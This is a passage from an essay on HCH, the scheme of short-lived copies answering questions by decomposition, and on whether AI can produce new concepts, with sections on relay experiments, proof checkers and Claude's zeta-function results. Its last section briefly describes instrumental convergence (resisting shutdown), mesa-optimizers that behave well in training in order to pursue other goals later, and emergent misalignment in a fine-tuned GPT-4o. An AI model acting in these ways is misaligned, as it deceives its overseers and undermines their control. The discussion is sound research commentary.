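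His assumption that the gain depends on current understanding is reasonable. If each answer instead covered a fixed share of the distance to the solution, ten answers worth 10 percent each would solve any problem. But one answer helps much more with some problems than with others. A student who has to write 1/(*a* + *bi*) in the form *c* + *di* is almost finished after asking how to make the denominator real. Someone who wants to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes makes almost no progress by asking how close together primes can be.

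It is harder to believe that understanding keeps growing at the same rate. Harth himself says that real progress is uneven and that people get stuck. When that happens, *c* is zero, and a million questions are worth no more than twenty. Tartaglia, for instance, would not have reached the idea of expectation by asking more questions of the same kind. A long life makes it possible to find a better question, but the model assumes this happens at a steady rate.

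The model also assumes that a node's understanding disappears when its time runs out. The gap between 7 and *e*¹⁰⁰ depends more on that assumption than on any of the numbers.

### Notes, returning copies and better questions

Copies could work in sequence instead of in a tree. *A Taxonomy of Approaches to Capability Amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that studied decomposition, calls this iteration. Each copy receives the question, the number of turns left and the previous copy's notes. The method works as long as each copy has time to read and write the notes.

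Harth's model can be extended to such a chain. If each copy instantly recovered all of its predecessor's understanding from the notes, understanding would grow sevenfold with every copy, and the chain would reach *e*¹⁰⁰ after 53 copies. If each recovered only half, reaching *e*¹⁰⁰ would take 82 copies. If each recovered less than about 15 percent, more understanding would be lost in each handover than a copy could add by working, and the chain would never get beyond what one copy can do.

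Reading also takes time. If it uses up half of each copy's questions and half the understanding still gets through, the chain needs nearly 400 copies, which is no obstacle for HCH. If it uses up three quarters, the chain goes backwards. Notes tend to get longer as work accumulates, so a chain could start well and then stall when reading takes all day. A critic of Christiano's imagined a scientist who spends her whole week digesting the work so far, then vanishes and is replaced by another who does the same. Copies can delay the stall by spending some turns only on shortening and organizing the notes. Whether they can delay it forever depends on how far the subject can be compressed, which the model does not determine.

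Harth thinks that strong HCH, where nodes can return to earlier copies, helps with missing context but not with the other obstacles. In Yudkowsky's challenge, a copy gets one day in total, so a node that returns to it only uses more of the same day. If the copy instead got a new day with every question and kept its memories, it would be a long-lived thinker, and Harth's obstacles would largely disappear. But Christiano had a practical reason for short lives, because he wanted AI systems to learn by imitating people at work, and researchers can record many more people working for a day than for a year.

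A node could also ask its helpers which questions to ask. Harth doubts that this saves much work, because if good questions come from understanding, then finding the best one is about as hard as solving the problem. Later in the work, the node has to ask how to think about the problem given everything it has found out, which means explaining all of that first. His experience of writing was similar. He spent his first essays on the wrong questions, and thinks he would not have discovered this without trying to answer them. When he is stuck, he usually wants another angle rather than help with a particular subproblem.

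These obstacles are less serious for concepts that are easy to explain. A student can learn in an afternoon why Anne should get 48 coins, so a copy that thought of expectation could teach it to other copies within their day. Gettier's argument is even easier to teach. Yudkowsky's example requires calculus, which takes months to learn well. Christiano's copies should therefore do best with concepts that are hard to think of but easy to explain. Several of the philosophical advances that needed no new tools were of this kind.

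### The mathematics relay

Christiano had asked for tests, and people ran two. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the first, which ran between September and November 2018. Volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and the previous players' notes and code, add to them, and leave them for the next player.

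In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that a player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for each problem, so the relay was probably much less efficient. However, they did not have people solve the same problems alone, and the work was spread unevenly, with only 25 of the problems getting more than five turns.

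The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total and made substantial progress. They did not solve the problem, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found. A player would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes to find it.

One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Turns went better when a previous player had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Another participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that problems were usually solved by one person who ignored them and did everything in a single turn. If so, those solutions provide little evidence about whether decomposition works.

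Even good notes can do harm. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. When they also passed on their theories of why it worked, the next person sometimes did worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged further experiments. A chain of copies could pass on a framework with the same effect, just as it could pass on fixation.

### Arguments judged one step at a time

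In 2020 Ought tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built a tree of smaller claims and quotations to support it, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be correct. The original claim counted as true only if every step passed.

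The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When they judged the steps of the full trees, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. Rejecting every claim would have been 51 percent accurate. But the researchers chose the passing mark and the way of combining judgments after seeing the data. With two other reasonable choices, accuracy fell to 59 and 55 percent.

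Some of the errors illustrate Harth's point about text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, for example by mentioning that one of them had finished college, but no short quotation did, so each judge missed it despite seeing a fair sample of the words.

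Neither experiment tested whether people could invent a concept. Ought's judges evaluated arguments by people who had read the entire review, and the claims used ordinary ideas. The relay's players had to solve problems themselves, but other people had already solved them all with known mathematics. The players were also strangers with different habits, whereas copies of Hugh would at least understand one another's abbreviations. A better test would give people a subject none of them knows and a problem that requires an idea they have not met. Harth proposed a similar test, in which people with at most 30 minutes each, working in a structure like strong HCH, would have to solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. He thought there was an 85 percent chance that Ought would not succeed at this test, although the textbook would supply the concepts.

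### Is HCH a bureaucracy?

Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He thinks people can see the problem without an experiment, because large organizations already divide intellectual work among people who each understand a small part of it, and they do it badly.

Bureaucrats often have selfish aims, which copies of Hugh would not have towards one another. Wei Dai pointed out that nearly all economic theories of why organizations waste effort assume that the members want different things. Wentworth replied that most officials he has met are trying to help, and that the main difficulty is information. Another participant gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million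 chance of infection they took on. Although they trusted one another completely, the price saved them a great deal of argument, because nobody had known how much each activity was worth to the others.

Wentworth thinks the scarce thing is a good way to split a problem. A business owner knows what she needs from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually get a better one. An engineer who agreed with him said that ten people can design a complicated device together only if they constantly explain things to one another, since a fault in a laser may be easiest to fix by changing the software. Replacing them with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

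A defender of HCH answered that all this shows it to be inefficient, which its supporters already accept. Instead of splitting the question, the first node could pass it unchanged to a scientific community of copies, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing one another, and more than 99 percent of the work could go into checking. This is a fair reply about what HCH could do in principle, because an organization with unlimited effort can succeed even if it wastes nearly all of it.

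Wentworth insists that ability is also a limit. If Hugh does not know enough about a subject to tell an expert from a convincing fraud, he probably cannot tell who is good at telling them apart either, so asking more copies doesn't help. Messages that persuade people to pass them on will also reach the top more often, whether or not they are true. He is less pessimistic about society-like arrangements in which small teams work together for a long time, but the copies would then no longer be short-lived, as the problem requires.

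His objection is strongest where nobody has an independent test. Copies who knew only arithmetic could check a proposed method for training neural networks by running it and seeing whether the errors fell, even if none of them understood why it worked. Pascal could check his answer against Fermat's. A copy who receives a new concept of free will has no such test, and has to judge the concept within a day, using the same habits of thought as the copy who proposed it.

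## What computers, proof checkers and experiments would add

So far Hugh's copies have had only one another to consult. The design could also include a library, a computer, a proof checker or a laboratory. Each would remove a particular obstacle but also have a drawback.

### A library

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros ask readers to imagine that every book, article and notebook has vanished. Philosophers would be much worse off, because writing frees them from relying on memory and lets them learn from people in other centuries. The history of probability supports this. Tartaglia struggled with the problem of points although someone had already solved a harder version in a manuscript that apparently never reached him.

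A library makes up for gaps in Hugh's knowledge. The copies in Yudkowsky's challenge could look up calculus instead of inventing it. But a node with one day cannot work through a course that takes months, so a library mostly helps with things people can use without mastering the subject, such as a formula or a figure.

Books also pass on their writers' framework. Pacioli's textbook, for example, taught its readers to ask how to reward the player in the lead. The library's date matters too, because a modern library contains Bernoulli's concept of probability, which one from 1650 lacks. If the copies solved a problem with modern books, nobody could conclude that they would have invented the concept themselves.

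### A computer

In 2012, four years before HCH, Christiano described a simulated thinker with a vastly powerful computer. He was formalizing indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for setting a machine's goal by describing how people would work out what they want, instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano started with a mathematical description of one person's brain, then defined a simple virtual world in which this person has the computer, can think for a very long time, and finally writes down a way of scoring possible futures. The machine's goal is to achieve a high score by whatever method she would write down. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the machine can reason about the definition.

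She could use the computer to run copies of herself for months or centuries, so HCH's short working day would not hold her back. She could also use brute-force search, which means trying every possibility. To find a proof of some statement, the computer would:

1. List every string of symbols, starting with the shortest.
2. Check whether each line of the string is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.
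3. Stop at the first string that passes and ends with the statement.

If the statement has a proof, this procedure will eventually find it. No step requires anyone to know what the symbols mean, so the search can produce a proof that nobody understands. She could search for a program in the same way, by running each candidate on a test and stopping any that take too long.

A computer can solve Ramanujan's puzzle about house numbers without using the pattern that connects the answers. By trying every length of street, it finds house 6 of 8, 35 of 49, 204 of 288 and 1,189 of 1,681, apart from the case of a street with a single house. Each house number is six times the previous one minus the one before that, so 6 × 204 − 35 = 1,189. Someone who knows continued fractions can produce all the solutions and explain the pattern.

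Brute force is one answer to Yudkowsky's objection that the copies could not write a program much more intelligent than themselves. They could test every program on how well it trains neural networks, and might find one better than Hessian-free optimization without anyone learning what curvature is. No real computer could run that many steps, but Christiano's imaginary one could.

The other drawback is that the result is only as good as the test. A search for a proof gives her what she wanted because the test is whether the proof follows the rules. But if she tests an account of free will by whether it convinces her, the search will return a string of symbols that convinces her, whether or not it is true.

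She also cannot learn how the world is from computing power alone. A simulation works out the consequences of the laws and starting conditions someone enters. She could simulate one universe for each possible value of the speed in Ignatowski's equations, but she would still need a measurement to know which one is hers.

Facts about her own mind are an exception, because she has a description of her brain. To find out whether a defendant's race influences her, she could give the same case to many copies of herself, change only the defendant's race, and compare the verdicts. Hugh's copies could run a similar experiment by asking some fresh copies about the footbridge first and others about the runaway trolley first. Such experiments would reveal a good deal about Hugh's biases but much less about other people's.

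### A proof checker

The longest chain in the mathematics relay probably failed because of one faulty line of code. A proof checker deals with this problem. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean has a small trusted core, called the kernel, which checks every step against fixed logical rules, however the proof was found. A node could therefore use another copy's lemma without spending its day checking it, because the kernel would reject a persuasive but invalid proof.

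To use a proof checker, people have to write everything in a formal language and make sure the formal statement means what they intended. In Strawson's example, a checker could confirm that many actions are free* without answering the woman's question about freedom.

### A laboratory

Laboratory experiments supply missing facts. They can also produce unexpected results, such as the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, which give people a reason to doubt their framework.

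Extra copies cannot shorten the time an experiment takes. Some of the children tested on Molyneux's question repeated the test months after surgery, long after a node with one day would have finished. A later node could read the result, but waiting for a real-world experiment breaks HCH's assumption that replies arrive instantly. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, similarly thinks that once there are enormous numbers of capable AI systems, the important delays will come from having to deal with the physical world.

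### Sixty sub-agents and the zeta function

A language model can start more copies of itself, give each a question and combine their answers. Of existing systems, these teams most closely resemble HCH, but their copies can work for hours, run programs and share files. They also start with broad training, including on much published mathematics, whereas Hugh's copies know only what Hugh knows.

One such team worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann connected with the prime numbers in 1859, equals zero at infinitely many points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line, called the critical line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not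 a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner, who contributed little beyond encouragement, told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which checked ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.

The first breakthrough was a proof that at least half the zeros are on the line. It uses a large table of numbers that mathematicians can calculate either from the zeros or from the primes. Such a table has a set of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Suppose a stretch of the function has *N* zeros, none of them repeated. Some number *s* of them are on the line, and the others form *p* pairs, because zeros off the line come in pairs. So *s* + 2*p* = *N*. The argument, leaving out small errors, is then:

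1. Each zero on the line, and each pair off it, adds at most one positive eigenvalue, so there are at most *s* + *p* positive ones.
2. The primes show that the eigenvalues add up to *N* and their squares to 4*N*/3. Numbers with those totals must include at least *N*² ÷ (4*N*/3) = 3*N*/4 positive ones.
3. So *s* + *p* is at least 3*N*/4, and 2*s* + 2*p* is at least 3*N*/2. Subtracting *s* + 2*p* = *N* leaves *s* ≥ *N*/2.

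A sharper inequality for the last two steps gives two thirds, and a better choice of table gives 67.2 percent.

Most of the ingredients were old. Hugh Montgomery had done the calculation with primes in 1973, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis to interpret the result. Later mathematicians showed that much of his method works without that assumption. In 2000, Enrico Bombieri used the negative eigenvalues to count zeros off the critical line. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) describes the new ingredient as a "linear-algebraic reading" of a sum others had already studied. The paper also proves that no argument of this type can show that more than about 68.2 percent of the zeros are unrepeated, so the method is close to its limit.

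Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) describes how a sub-agent found the argument. The Claude in charge had told it to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting negative eigenvalues. After about 50 minutes, the sub-agent concluded that this count was zero in every range it could compute, so there was "nothing to fit". An hour and a half later, after a long silence, it wrote out an argument that counted the positive eigenvalues instead. It reported back after three and a half hours, and the Claude in charge replied that the result was probably wrong.

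This is encouraging for HCH, because a copy that received a badly chosen question found a better one. But the instructions had named the general goal, and the copy had three and a half hours of a fast model's time, had read the files of three earlier sub-agents, and knew the literature. The published record omits the model's private reasoning, so it doesn't show how the idea arose.

James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, found Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism hard to see. Within a month he had replaced the table Claude had used to reach the idea with a single inequality, which let him apply a version of Montgomery's theorem directly and showed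 that the idea did not depend on the table.

### A famous problem that needed no new concept

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a strip whose horizontal coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The Riemann hypothesis rules out every zero to the right of the critical line at ½. The weaker version rules out zeros to the right of some line short of 1. Before the announcement, nobody had ruled out zeros arbitrarily close to 1.

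According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques came from his work and that of Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, and both helped other number theorists understand how the proof works. Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

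The experts learned that their methods could do more than they had thought. They had taken the lack of progress as a sign that a concept was missing, when the existing ones were enough. Philosophers who think the mind–body problem needs a concept nobody has yet could be making the same mistake, though no proof has shown that they are.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge was one of two Anthropic mathematicians who had studied the August result. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

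The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checker and its library of mathematics, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. They had confirmed that the formal statement in the library expresses Riemann's hypothesis, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. To check the formal statement, people still had to read a definition and decide whether it meant what Riemann meant.

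*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far a certain sum over the primes can rise above its expected value. Standard analysis then shows from this limit that no zero lies to the right of the critical line. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either.

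The hard estimate comes from Alpöge's analogy with a method Sergei Stepanov used for equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The chain's length grows with the square root of the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of a million terms needs about a thousand lifts.

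Alpöge therefore supplied the direction, earlier mathematicians the method and the operations, and Claude a way to connect them. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, so this too is a recombination. It could still be a new concept, since Bernoulli's concept of probability also combined two old ideas. A better test is whether people can now ask questions or consider theories that they couldn't before, which requires them to understand the idea.

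### Whether an unread proof gives anyone a concept

According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof two days after the announcement. Alpöge had a version in ordinary prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it.

People gained something from the proof before anyone understood it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", which now hold without the "if". If progress is convergence on true answers, this could hardly be a clearer case, since experts agreed within about a day. Understanding grew much less at first. Even if the code contains a new concept, it is not yet a conceptual innovation for people if nobody can explain or use it. Unlimited computing power could likewise leave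 the simulated thinker knowing that many theorems are true without understanding why.

A possible objection is that Claude can use the idea even if no person can. That would matter if the question were about AI systems' own progress. It matters less for HCH, where a person is supposed to recognize the final answer as what she would have concluded.

The period in which nobody understood the proof may be short. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers. It explains how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality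 to thirteen further assumptions that it doesn't fully prove.

The checker makes this work much safer, because anyone who shortens the proof can find out within hours whether it still holds. Some of the reduction may come only from removing repetition, but a good definition can also make a proof much shorter, as it did for Boolos's dominoes. The shortening may therefore be a sign that people and AI systems are finding the concepts the first version lacked.

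### Philosophy without a checker

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Yudkowsky reacted to the proof by predicting that the same methods would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most philosophical questions can't be definitely tested.

A proof checker can test whether the conclusion of a philosophical argument follows from its premises. Clay and Ontiveros give the example of an argument against eliminative materialism, roughly the view that mental states as people ordinarily think of them do not exist. The first premise is that it is possible for a physical duplicate of a person to lack consciousness. The second is that if this is possible, eliminative materialism is false. Any checker would confirm that the conclusion follows. But philosophers who disagree about the conclusion almost always disagree about the first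 premise, which a checker takes as given.

Even so, testing the logic can be useful. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used computer provers to check Gödel's argument for the existence of God. A later version of the argument was valid, but a prover found that the premises in Gödel's own manuscript contradicted one another, which readers had missed for decades.

Clay and Ontiveros want philosophers to help build tools for philosophical work. They describe six kinds, for recommending reading, summarizing the literature, mapping how positions are related, imitating a philosopher or the supporter of a view, translating arguments into logic, and reasoning from large sets of premises. They argue that such tools would help people find errors and alternatives, and so reach more true views. In 2023 they thought the first three kinds likely within a decade, but allowed until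 2100 for translation into logic and automated reasoning. By 2026, AI systems were doing both on a huge scale in mathematics.

In philosophy, the difficulty is judging the output, and Clay and Ontiveros accept that people would have to judge it. They imagine a system that works like a journal, in which philosophers submit premises and rules of inference, and reviewers reject any set that is too far from being sound. But reviewers who favour physicalism would accept different premises from reviewers who reject it, so the system would probably end up with several sets of views, each consistent but incompatible with the others. Philosophers who share Beebee's goal of finding out which sets are coherent would welcome that, but anyone who wants to know which set is true would still have to choose.

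Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. In a guest essay for Forethought, a research organization, he argues that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that it can be done by reasoning without experiments. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. No experiment would tell you which choice is rational. He expects AI systems to make faster progress in philosophy than in empirical fields because they would not have to wait for laboratory experiments. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

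He is right that AI systems could produce arguments very quickly. But questions about time and about bias in juries needed findings as well as reasoning, and a subject without experiments has no experimental results to settle its disputes. If twentieth-century philosophy had moved a hundred times faster, it would have produced Gettier's cases and all the attempted repairs within a year, and philosophers would still have disagreed as they did in the 2009 survey.

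Bentham's Bulldog accepts that most philosophical answers are unverifiable, but replies that evolution gave people some philosophical knowledge, such as that the external world is real, without selecting for it. He argues that AI developers who deliberately aim for philosophical ability should do better. Street drew nearly the opposite conclusion about values from the same premise. If evolution distorted people's moral judgments, an AI trained on human writing inherits the distortion, and more careful reasoning will mainly make its distorted judgments consistent. Bentham's Bulldog mentions this possibility and does not think anyone can rule it out.

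He describes two plans for doing without a checker. In one, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the improved systems grade their successors, and so on. This works only if people and AIs can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought said on the organization's podcast that he doubted repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Grading errors could also accumulate, since AI judges can be too lenient, as the one in the Counterexample Game was.

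The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Developers would build several systems with different principles of reasoning, for example about how far to trust intuitions. They would see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematical problems, and then ask those systems the philosophical questions. This plan is better because it uses a real test, which would eliminate principles that lead to bad predictions. But two systems can do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree on questions that can't be checked. For example, a system that trusts the intuition about the footbridge would make the same forecasts as one that dismisses it.

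Wei Dai has long doubted that AI systems' philosophical ability will improve along with their other abilities. In a June 2026 interview with Forethought, he discussed whether the wisdom of the leading systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in programming, mathematics and science. The proofs announced that autumn make the question more pressing, since they came from a field where results can be checked automatically. He also discussed what he calls illegible problems, extremely important issues that almost nobody has noticed. A team of AI agents does not help with these until a human or an AI thinks to ask about them.

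The interview also covered whether people need to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, before they can trust AIs with questions about the long-run future. Wei Dai has suggested elsewhere that some of those questions require an account of the right way to reflect that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Such an account would do for philosophy some of what Lean's rules do for mathematics, but people would have to find it by philosophical argument, with no checker to verify the result.

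## Where the concepts of AI alignment research came from

AI alignment research is young enough that its main concepts have known dates and authors. Its early questions were largely philosophical, such as how a rational agent would act, and early researchers had no powerful AI systems to experiment on. The field therefore provides a small, recent sample for studying how people form new concepts and whether they need more than reflection to do so.

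### Ideas that came from thinking

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims. A system with the goal of winning at chess has reasons to acquire computers and to stop people from switching it off, and so does a system with the goal of curing a disease. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described this tendency in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom named it and stated it as a general thesis in 2012. Omohundro borrowed expected utility theory from economics, in which a rational agent chooses the action with the best average result by its own standard. The theory gave a reason to expect these aims in systems of any design, but the idea did not require it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had earlier suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build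 more computers.

Updateless decision theory grew out of puzzles. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted one on the discussion site LessWrong. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you receive $10,000, but only if the predictor expected that you would have paid $100 on tails. It has landed tails, and the predictor asks you for the $100. Paying now can only lose you money. But if you had chosen a policy before the toss, you would have chosen to pay, because that policy is worth

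½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Five months later Wei Dai proposed that an agent should follow whichever policy looked best before it observed anything, instead of updating on its observations and then choosing. He stated the problem for a computer program that knows its own code and must decide what output to give for each input. He described the proposal as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with some of his own.

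Wei Dai later described how he came to such questions. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) he gives the approximate age at which he took up each subject:

- 10: science.
- 15: philosophy of science, because he wanted to understand the scientific method.
- 20: probability theory, which seemed to solve the philosophy of science but led to puzzles about copying and forgetting.
- 25: decision theory, because he wondered where probability comes from.
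- 35: metaphilosophy, because decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy.
- 45: why almost nobody else works on metaphilosophy.

If he was at least 45 in 2023, he had been interested in decision theory for at least about six years when he proposed the updateless version. He may have proposed it in response to Nesov's puzzle, but he had prepared for a long time by then.

Each step looked obvious to Wei Dai, but he estimates that 90 to 99 percent of the people who got as far as each one didn't take it. Four steps lead from science to metaphilosophy, so even if only 90 percent stopped at each step, one in 10,000 people who start from science would reach metaphilosophy. This is a problem for HCH because if Hugh would stop at the philosophy of science, all his copies probably would too.

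A commenter who was building a company objected that people reason very badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more philosophy from running the company than from thinking hard in isolation. Wei Dai asked for past examples of this working, and the commenter offered mostly personal experience. But Wei Dai also writes that he is not making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself, which gives the objection some support.

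Iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for approximating HCH with a trained model, also came from reflection. A person answers questions with help from several copies of the model, developers train a new model to imitate the person and helpers together, and the new model becomes the next helper. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar loop. Its neural network suggested moves, a search that ran the network many times found better ones, and the network learned to predict the search's choices.

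Christiano described amplification in 2016, before DeepMind published the similar AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. He wrote that month that AlphaGo Zero was a proof of concept for this kind of design, so it gave him evidence that the loop could work, not the original idea. His 2012 proposal about a simulated thinker with a powerful computer is a more likely starting point, and he took about four years to get from there to HCH and amplification.

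The concept of mesa-optimization came from reflection on a scientific discovery. Training a neural network is a search for parameters that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens if this search produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from "mesa", a proposed opposite of "meta", and argued that its goal could differ from the one its developers trained it on. Their main example was evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception.

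Other writers had already made the comparison with evolution, and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar danger under the name "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues added separate names for the goal used in training and the goal the network learns. This let people ask when the two differ, and describe a network that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Someone could have imagined this before Darwin, but would have had no real example to show that it happens.

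### Ideas that used borrowed mathematics

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory requires a probability of 1 for anything that follows from the axioms, so it doesn't allow a person to be 10 percent sure that some distant digit of π is a 7. Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic theory in 1967. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked on parts of the problem for some time before they found a general solution in 2016.

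Garrabrant and colleagues based their solution on betting markets. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 percent. They required prices that no efficient trading program can use to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for digits with no pattern that an efficient program could find, a program could profit by selling those shares. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Christiano had used for *J* = *R*[*J*], to show that suitable prices exist even though traders react to them.

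Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had connected belief with betting by the 1930s, so the main ideas were old. The question, and the decision to apply these ideas to mathematical statements, came from reflection. But it is hard to see how anyone could have stated the solution without both probability theory and Turing's concept of computation, which is used to define the traders.

The concept of superposition began when researchers examining image-recognition networks found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. It was not obvious how the network could then keep the features apart.

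The mathematics of compressed sensing helps to explain it. If at most *k* out of *n* numbers are not zero, then roughly

*k* log(*n*/*k*)

well-chosen measurements are enough to recover all *n*, up to a constant factor. For 5 nonzero numbers out of 1,000, the formula gives about 26. Nelson Elhage and colleagues made this connection in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they trained tiny networks to squeeze several features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. With five features and two numbers, a network kept only two features if all five were usually present. If each was rarely present, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

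### A result that surprised its discoverers

Jan Betley and colleagues had been studying whether language models can describe behaviors they learn in training, such as writing computer code with security flaws. In February 2025 they reported that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of such code, also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it gave answers like this about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

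In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned, although the code was the same, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. Before publishing, the researchers put their result in a long list of possible findings and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. The respondents found the actual result very surprising.

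This result is an example of what reflection can miss. Afterwards, people could explain it by saying that the model had learned to act like a malicious character, an explanation that uses no new mathematics. They could have thought of it beforehand, but hardly anyone had a reason to.

### What the sample can support

| Main source | Concept | What prompted it | What it borrowed | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
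| Reflection | Instrumental convergence | How any capable system would act | Expected utility theory | Four years from first paper to general thesis |
| Reflection | Updateless decision theory | Puzzles about predictors and copies | Probability, computer programs | Probably six years or more |
| Reflection | Iterated amplification | How to define considered judgment | Little beyond recursion | About four years |
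| Reflection | Mesa-optimization | Training as a kind of search | The example of evolution | Several years of informal discussion |
| Imported formalism | Logical induction | Uncertainty about unproved statements | Betting markets, a fixed-point theorem | About 50 years after Hacking's attempt |
| Imported formalism | Superposition | Neurons that respond to unrelated things | Compressed sensing | Two years from hypothesis to toy model |
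| Experiment | Emergent misalignment | Odd behaviour in a retrained model | Little | Probably months |

Four of the seven concepts came mainly from reflection, but the people who did the reflecting already knew about probability, computation and evolution. Wei Dai's version of his theory relies on the concept of a program, and Hubinger's relies on the idea of training one. The sample shows that people can do a lot with tools they already have, but it gives little evidence of what they could have done without them.

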